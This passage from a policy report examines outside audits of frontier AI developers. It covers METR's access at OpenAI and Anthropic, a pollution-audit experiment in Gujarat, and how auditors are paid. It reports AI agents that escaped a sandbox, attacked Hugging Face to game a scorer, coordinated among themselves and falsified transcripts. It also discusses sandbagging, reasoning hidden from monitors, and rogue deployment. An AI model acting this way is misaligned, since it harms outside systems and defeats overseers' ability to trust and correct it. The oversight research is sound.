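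Neither the Illinois Act nor the White House accord distinguishes between the two claims. The Act's thresholds concern the developer's size, and the yearly audit is due whichever claim the developer makes. Under the access levels, both claims would get the same access if they concerned the same new model. The AALs would allow an auditor to choose a higher level for a company because a false claim about escape could do more harm. But that reason depends on the potential harm, so an equally harmful error in the virology score would justify the same level, even though the score is far easier to check.

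AEF-1's condition is the only one described here that makes access depend directly on what the evaluator is trying to establish. An evaluator testing the sandbox claim could use it to demand records of the model at work or access to its internals. The Illinois Act could have a similar effect if its auditors adopt financial auditing standards. Neither guarantees the extra months or new methods that testing the sandbox claim may require.

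Lawmakers have a good reason to base audit requirements on company size and dates. Anyone can check a company's revenue or whether a year has passed, but how hard a claim is to verify is a matter of judgement. A developer that wanted a cheap audit could argue that its claims were simple, and an auditor paid by the hour could argue that they were hard to verify.

Financial regulators let auditors judge the risk, then inspect some of the finished audits themselves. The AALs include a similar check only from AAL-3 upwards, where an oversight body can inspect the audit. In Illinois, the state receives a redacted report, but the Act does not create an inspector to judge whether the auditor did enough work. A rule that made audit depth depend on difficulty would probably need such an inspector.

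## What outside assessors were allowed to see, 2025 to 2026

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outside assessors mostly see what developers agree to show them. METR usually describes its access when it publishes its findings. In six engagements between August 2025 and November 2026, that access ranged from testing a single OpenAI model to having laptops and desks inside Anthropic.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

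Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR evaluated whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and operating without human control, or by deliberate sabotage. The main result, reported in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, was that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that the model did not pose a catastrophic risk in any of the three ways. Automating a company's AI research would involve far longer tasks, so the measurement did not have to be very precise.

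The measurement would have been worthless if GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed, so METR used another AI to review the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, and exposed many cases of cheating. But a chain of thought is good evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to make it look innocent. METR could not test that from outside, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny.

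METR put a similar checklist to Anthropic later that month and printed the text in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each assumption, the company had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain its answer. These are some of the main ones:

| What the company is asked to confirm | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability | A low score would not mean that the ability is absent |
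| The chain of thought is unaltered, and training did not penalise signs of bad intentions in it | Someone reading it could miss those intentions |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible words | It could work out a plan without writing any of it down |
| Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform during training | It might be doing so in METR's tests |
| METR's access is enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | METR's scores would be too low |
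| The company has no other information that is essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities | METR could reach the wrong conclusion from sound tests |

OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, but for several of the assumptions METR had only the company's word. Financial auditors also collect written statements from management, but their standards do not let these replace other evidence. METR therefore had to rely on the checklist more than financial auditors rely on such statements. With the checklist, METR was at least relying on specific answers that someone could later show to be wrong, rather than on a general trust in the company. METR asked Anthropic to share its answers with Anthropic's own employees, which gave those who knew better a chance to object.

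METR worked on GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement, and the report went through legal review before publication.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by the company's own models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. The whole argument rested on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work; that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks; and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

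A small METR team reviewed this argument over about ten weeks, starting on August 20. The team read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples of data from the company's behaviour tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous the model was. Anthropic filled in the checklist, and METR then asked for more detail on five points.

One of those requests led Anthropic to change its report. METR had asked how much pressure training had put on the model's chain of thought by rewarding or penalising what the model wrote there. Such pressure can teach a model to stop mentioning bad intentions without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised the affected sections. This looks like an honest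 mistake, and it would have stayed in the report if METR had used a checklist with no follow-up questions.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic advertised for volunteers internally and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence. If half of the relevant employees would have contradicted a false answer, there would be a 50% chance of missing it with one interview and about a 3% chance with five independent interviews.

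METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic relied partly on this estimate to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. METR received only some of the method behind it.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but it disputed parts of the reasoning. It thought that Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned aims out of its chain of thought without ever reasoning about doing so. The model might also recognise tests without writing that down, which would weaken the evidence from the behaviour tests on which Anthropic relied heavily. METR took little reassurance from the experiments in which auditors had found a planted aim, because the planted behaviour was so broad and easy to trigger. It accepted the conclusion partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason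 that gets weaker with each new model.

The review seems to have improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, while the final version listed 3 and 9. Under their nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could check METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR considered the redactions in Anthropic's report justified because they covered training details that competitors could use.

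METR published its next review, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It again agreed that the risk from misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's behaviour tests were. The tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and evaluation awareness might have weakened them, so METR suspected they had missed other things too. In its full review (2026), METR also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it had not released.

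METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was right to count this evidence, since people would probably have noticed by then if the model often misbehaved badly, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the survey and the rest of the report had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests since the release suggested that the model could not do research in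 key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

METR published two more reviews that autumn, both of Anthropic's August risk report. One, dated October 20 in METR's *Updates*, covered misalignment. The other covered automated research, and for it METR could use data from its concurrent study of the pace of research at Anthropic.

In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall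 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In May, METR could say that Anthropic had not shown what it claimed. In November, with the extra access, it had enough data to say that the company's public account was probably wrong in one respect, and in which direction.

### Four companies and a silent exit

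For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question based on its own concerns, not a developer's report. A company might never make a claim about this risk in a form that an outsider could check.

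Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR also ran its own tests and used public sources. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts for much of what happened inside them, such as how closely they monitored their agents.

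METR organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that would be hard to stop. It expected this to change considerably within months. The Decoder later noted that the report also documented dozens of incidents in which agents acted against their developers' intentions.

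The agreements gave METR more editorial freedom than before. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit reports to a company for approval. This time METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made small changes in response to their comments.

METR openly reported that, in return, it had let any company leave the study, for any reason, until the company approved the use of its unpublished information. METR also agreed not to disclose that a company had left. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end. But the report would look the same if a fifth had taken part and withdrawn after seeing its results, so readers cannot take the four as a fair sample of the industry. Disclosing withdrawals would have avoided this problem, though perhaps fewer companies would have joined.

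The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A regulator deciding which of the four to inspect first would therefore learn little from the report, even though METR may have been able to form a view.

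These concessions probably affected the details more than the main conclusion, which was unflattering to the industry. METR stood by that conclusion and called for clearer rules on what companies should disclose.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

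OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. It also invited outsiders to study how the models had behaved. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher on contract to METR published their results on August 26. The three set out to answer seven questions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), including why agents had joined an attack they recognised as outside their task.

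OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and the investigators spent most of their effort on the last week. They did not examine related incidents during earlier training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. Readers who knew that METR had looked into the incident could easily have assumed that it had checked all of these.

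The original plan was for two days on site, from July 29 to July 31. After their first report, Wijk and colleagues had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller set. On that third visit they learned that a term they had taken for a stage of a project was the name an agent had given itself.

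By the end, the three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's full reasoning, as well as the messages and files from the main channel the agents had used. This evidence was unusually direct, but there was far too much to read in the six days they had, because each investigator would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

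The work produced a better account of the models' motives. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of an error, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Only someone who had read the agents' reasoning could tell the two explanations apart, and an assessor trying to predict a recurrence would look for different warning signs under each.

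The data lacked some of the agents' communication, including messages sent outside the main channel. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis covered only those that had used the main channel, so it could not show what the rest had done. The investigators never learned why many agents' records stopped early on July 12. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they found was on a small scale, but its presence in that many transcripts is a reason to examine the others much more closely.

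OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had contained more than 100. The investigators said the published report omitted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. They acknowledged that in some editorial decisions they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stood by their conclusions.

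### Employee-level access at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would get much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on misalignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

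This kind of access removes a weakness of all the earlier engagements, in which METR had to know what to ask for. An assessor working in the company's offices can come across a problem that nobody thought to include in a checklist, such as a platform where the filters are off.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter a good deal. One assumption in the 2025 checklist was that the model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible words, and this depends at least partly on the architecture. METR's staff may therefore still have to take Anthropic's word on whether a model can reason without the reasoning appearing in readable text.

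Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Whether they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge |
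| Highest | Much the same as an employee | On terms similar to the middle tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require it to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The chapter covers some of the hardest claims to verify, since an assessor may have to judge whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. If tiers were based on difficulty, SecureBio would have a strong case for more access. Anthropic has reasons for caution, because details of this work could help someone build a weapon, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio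 more access and freedom to publish after the review. For now, though, an evaluator's tier seems to depend more on its relationship with the company than on what it has to find out.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. The arrangement is also too new to judge by its results.

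### Measuring how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR's most extensive published study of a single company examined the pace of AI research at Anthropic. It appeared three weeks after the announcement about employee-level access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the work was separate from that access and had begun well before the announcement. He said Anthropic had started the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

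A small METR team worked on the study for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's report, the team saw Anthropic's internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and figures on training, computing power, staffing and code output. The team interviewed about 15 people, compared with one for the review a year before. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, met the team often and helped with the analysis. Anthropic kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases refused to provide relevant information. METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for accurate data.

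METR's headline result, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, comes mainly from an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not cover all the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. The interviews and surveys also pointed to a doubling, which makes the lowest figures less likely, but people are not very good at judging how much AI helps them.

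Lorica also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, research would proceed at 1.2 without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research could therefore be true, even though its models were improving at twice the old rate. Before outsiders can say whether a company has crossed a safety threshold, they need to know whether the threshold refers to the rate of model improvement or to AI's effect on research speed.

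METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from continuing over the next year. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its latest view. In auditing, this is ordinarily a sign that more work would still have been useful. METR was confident, however, that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

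The terms of publication were much weaker than those for the six embedded staff. Anthropic could redact any unpublished information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

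McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risk that concerned METR. This argument is reasonable, and stronger for this subject than for most, but the public still largely has to accept the finding on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. The narrower redaction rules for METR's embedded staff might not have changed that, because Anthropic counts information about computing and training as commercially sensitive.

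### Consent, incidents and difficulty

Difficulty mainly affected how METR used its access. The checklist focused on facts that tests could not reveal. When METR reviewed the 2025 report, it used its follow-up questions to examine the assumptions that seemed most important to the argument. It used internal data to study the pace of research inside a company, which is hard to infer from public models.

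METR had no right to more access when a claim was harder to assess. The developer decided whether to admit outsiders, what they could see and usually how long they could stay. The closest to an exception was at OpenAI, where two planned days became six because the investigators kept finding gaps in the data, but they still needed an invitation for each visit. If OpenAI had not invited them back after the first visit, the report would have relied on data they had found inadequate.

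Incidents seem to have had more influence on whether developers consent to outside assessment. OpenAI opened its records within weeks of discovering the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic offered employee-level access after a summer in which its own models broke into outside systems. An incident gives a company a public reason to let outsiders in and gives outsiders something specific to investigate. But incidents are a poor basis for choosing which claims to examine, because claims that nobody has yet seen fail may be just as uncertain.

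Access is nevertheless getting deeper. METR at first tested a model and asked the developer to confirm a list of assumptions. A little over a year later, it was working inside a developer's offices. The 11-week study was still short by the standard of the AI Assurance Levels, though its access to internal records went well beyond what the lowest level requires. These examples also involve only one assessor, which had an established relationship with the companies. A newcomer probably could not have obtained the same access, however hard the claim was to check.

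| Engagement | Main access | Time and staff | Taken largely on the company's word | Terms of publication | What set the depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation | The model and its chain of thought | Before the August 2025 release | How OpenAI trained the model, and whether METR had seen its best performance | Legal review before publication | The release, and OpenAI's consent |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Unredacted reports and other internal material; one interview for the 2025 review | A small team for about ten weeks in 2025 | Details of training, including effective compute | Review for confidential information in 2025; redaction of any unpublished information in November 2026 | Anthropic's reporting schedule and consent |
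| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and unpublished information from four companies | An assessment window of four weeks | How the companies used and monitored AI | No approval of the final report, but redactions and a right to leave silently | METR's question, and the companies' consent |
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Three people, six days on site | That the missing data would not change the picture | Redaction of any unpublished information except scope and terms | An incident, then gaps in the data that OpenAI agreed to fill |
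| Study of research acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | A small team for 11 weeks | The accuracy of the data | Redaction of any unpublished information | A hard question, and Anthropic's invitation |
| Employee-level access at Anthropic | Laptops, offices, internal tools and staff | Six people, announced in October 2026 | The architecture of the models | No veto; redactions in predefined categories | Incidents, public pledges and Anthropic's consent |

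## Who controls the audit, and whether its findings are acted on

Developers choose their outside assessors and usually decide what those assessors can examine and publish. The best evidence on how this control affects audits comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Pollution suits this kind of study because a second team can repeat the auditor's measurements and check whether the auditor reported them honestly.

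### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator. The system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

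Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that many auditors were skipping measurements and making up the results.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers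 re-checked a sample of those plants too.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 65% of violations at plants that hired their own auditors to roughly 14%. For airborne particles, auditors reported readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, at 73% of the plants that chose them. Re-checks found readings in that range at only 19% of the plants.

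Better auditors do not explain the difference, because 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants. But the new rules may have led auditors to do more work as well as report more honestly, because the flat fee covered the cost of taking every measurement. Plants that could shop for a cheap and favorable report also got a shallower audit.

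Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the common pool, the re-checks and the bonus for accuracy. Two non-random comparisons hint that the bonus and the re-checks each helped. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new rules just when the bonus began, and audit firms whose readings had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants that still hired their own auditors. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an unmonitored auditor can take the money and still report inaccurately. Re-checks alone might also fall short if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

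### Why some plants cleaned up

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very high readings at the other plants influenced the 0.21 estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

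Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a bad one was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

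Manufacturers had already complained that the regulator never acted on the audits, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). They asked the Gujarat High Court to abolish the programme. In 2010 the court kept the programme and ordered the regulator to follow up on the reports. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

### Findings without a public response

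Assessors of frontier AI rarely have a regulator to follow up on their reports. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines whether developers respond to the reports anyway. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identifies 1,120 separate findings in them.

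Casper and colleagues classed 211 of these findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

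A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. This excluded private fixes and public ones that left out what prompted them. Anthropic did respond to an outsider when it corrected its 2025 risk report after METR's questions, but the correction would probably not qualify because it changed a document rather than a model or safeguard.

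The study therefore measures how often developers leave a public record, and the share of problems they leave unfixed could be much lower than 86%. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, 43% of the significant findings would still lack a response. Companies had also had little time to act on findings from the summer of 2026. Developers may stay silent because describing a weakness can help attackers and admitting one can help someone suing the company.

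When a developer doesn't say what it changed in response to an audit, later audits take more work, because the assessor has to look for the whole problem again instead of testing the change. METR gave an example of better disclosure in October 2025, when it published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, along with what OpenAI had done about them.

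Casper and colleagues found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. A frontier developer that ignores an adverse report therefore has much less to fear from regulators than the dirtiest plants in Gujarat did. Casper and colleagues conclude that formal rules for access, response and follow-up, modelled on those in sectors such as drugs and transport, could make developers respond more consistently.

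### Who chooses and pays the assessors

Most outside assessments begin when a developer invites or hires an assessor. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms either way. An invited assessor may face limits on what it can report, and a paid one has a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in the subject because they work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation. However, evaluators who spoke to NPR described a similarly unequal relationship.

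*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to their evaluators and funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Disclosed funding comes mostly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments.

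METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At Brundage and colleagues' rough price of $1 million per AAL-2 audit, that would pay for about 70 audits, so money no longer seems to be the main limit on METR's work.

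METR still depends on developers for access and for free use of their models. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both. Brundage and colleagues want assessors' access and finances to be secure whatever the assessors find, which no voluntary arrangement can guarantee.

Critics also question METR's connections. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that evaluators have been attacked for such links. These connections could bias an assessor in opposite directions. Staff may give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt, while funders who fear a catastrophe may welcome alarming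 results.

Other ties are easier to regulate. Assessors who used to work for a developer may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job there (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025). According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), evaluators have proposed minimum conditions on pay tied to results and on when an assessor should step aside.

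A common pool like the one in Gujarat would go further, because developers could pay into a fund while someone else chose the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example of companies cooperating on inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, had a reason to inspect carefully because, as the insurer, it would have to pay for faults it missed.

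### Control over what assessors learn and publish

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On October 14, METR responded with a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced its three tiers of access, under which it could block publication only in the lowest. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had become more open as the talks went on.

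The same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk, so some conflict is unavoidable. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models, and that attackers had later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

A developer's right to block publication distorts the public record in a way that better testing can't correct, even if every published report is honest. Suppose that 40 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and developers approve all the favourable reports but only half of the critical ones. The public then sees 80 reports, of which 20 (25%) are critical, instead of 40%.

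A dispute at OpenAI concerns an earlier stage, when assessors learn what to look for. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that October for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations and was finalising contracts with assessors.

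The two accounts may partly describe the same events. An employee who discusses a safety problem with an evaluator could also be sharing information that company policy protects, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether OpenAI applied its policy fairly. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

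If that fear is widespread, it could badly weaken an audit. If half of the employees who know the truth would reveal it, an assessor who interviews five of them has only about a 3% chance of missing a false answer. If fear reduced that share to one in ten, the chance would rise to 59%, and the assessor would need about 33 interviews to bring it back to 3%. Written permission for staff to speak privately to assessors could therefore greatly reduce the number of interviews needed.

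### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Some reformers want licensed private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, is a leading advocate. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* summarises the proposal and argues against it. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license organisations to check developers against them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain partial protection from some kinds of legal liability. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

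Freedman argues that having licensed organisations assess AI developers would separate technical facts from political decisions about what to do with them. Competition between these organisations is supposed to encourage them to find better ways of measuring safety, which matters because methods go out of date within months. The idea has some support in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed organisation every six months. California's SB 813 already provides for such organisations.

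Scholl objects that Freedman's organisations would compete to please the developers who pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to certify packages of loans as very safe. If an agency hesitated, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government approval, as Freedman's organisations would, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that refused to give a bank the rating it wanted would have lost business immediately.

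Research on ratings gives this argument some support. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex loan packages more accurately than its business team did. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

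Small penalties make leniency more attractive. Scholl notes that accountants for the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future profit from a client and will lose the client by reporting a failure. If the only penalty for a false report is a fine of that size, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is at least 87%, by the formula for inspection games. A damaged reputation would add to the penalty, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients. But Scholl argues that governments have since protected large accounting firms because so few are left.

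Customers may not demand strict audits either. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code, but a company buying an AI system may prefer fewer restrictions if most of the harm from a failure would fall on others. Legal protection for audited developers could make this worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

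The Gujarat case supports Scholl's diagnosis, since auditors there hid most violations even though they could lose their certification for false reports. It also suggests a remedy, because private auditors became far more honest once plants could no longer choose or pay them. Scholl accepts that assigning auditors at random would reduce the pressure to be lenient, but points out that it would also remove the competition meant to improve methods. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy could preserve some of that competition.

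Applying the remedy to AI would be difficult because few organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An assessor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, so an assessor might stay with a developer for several years before moving on.

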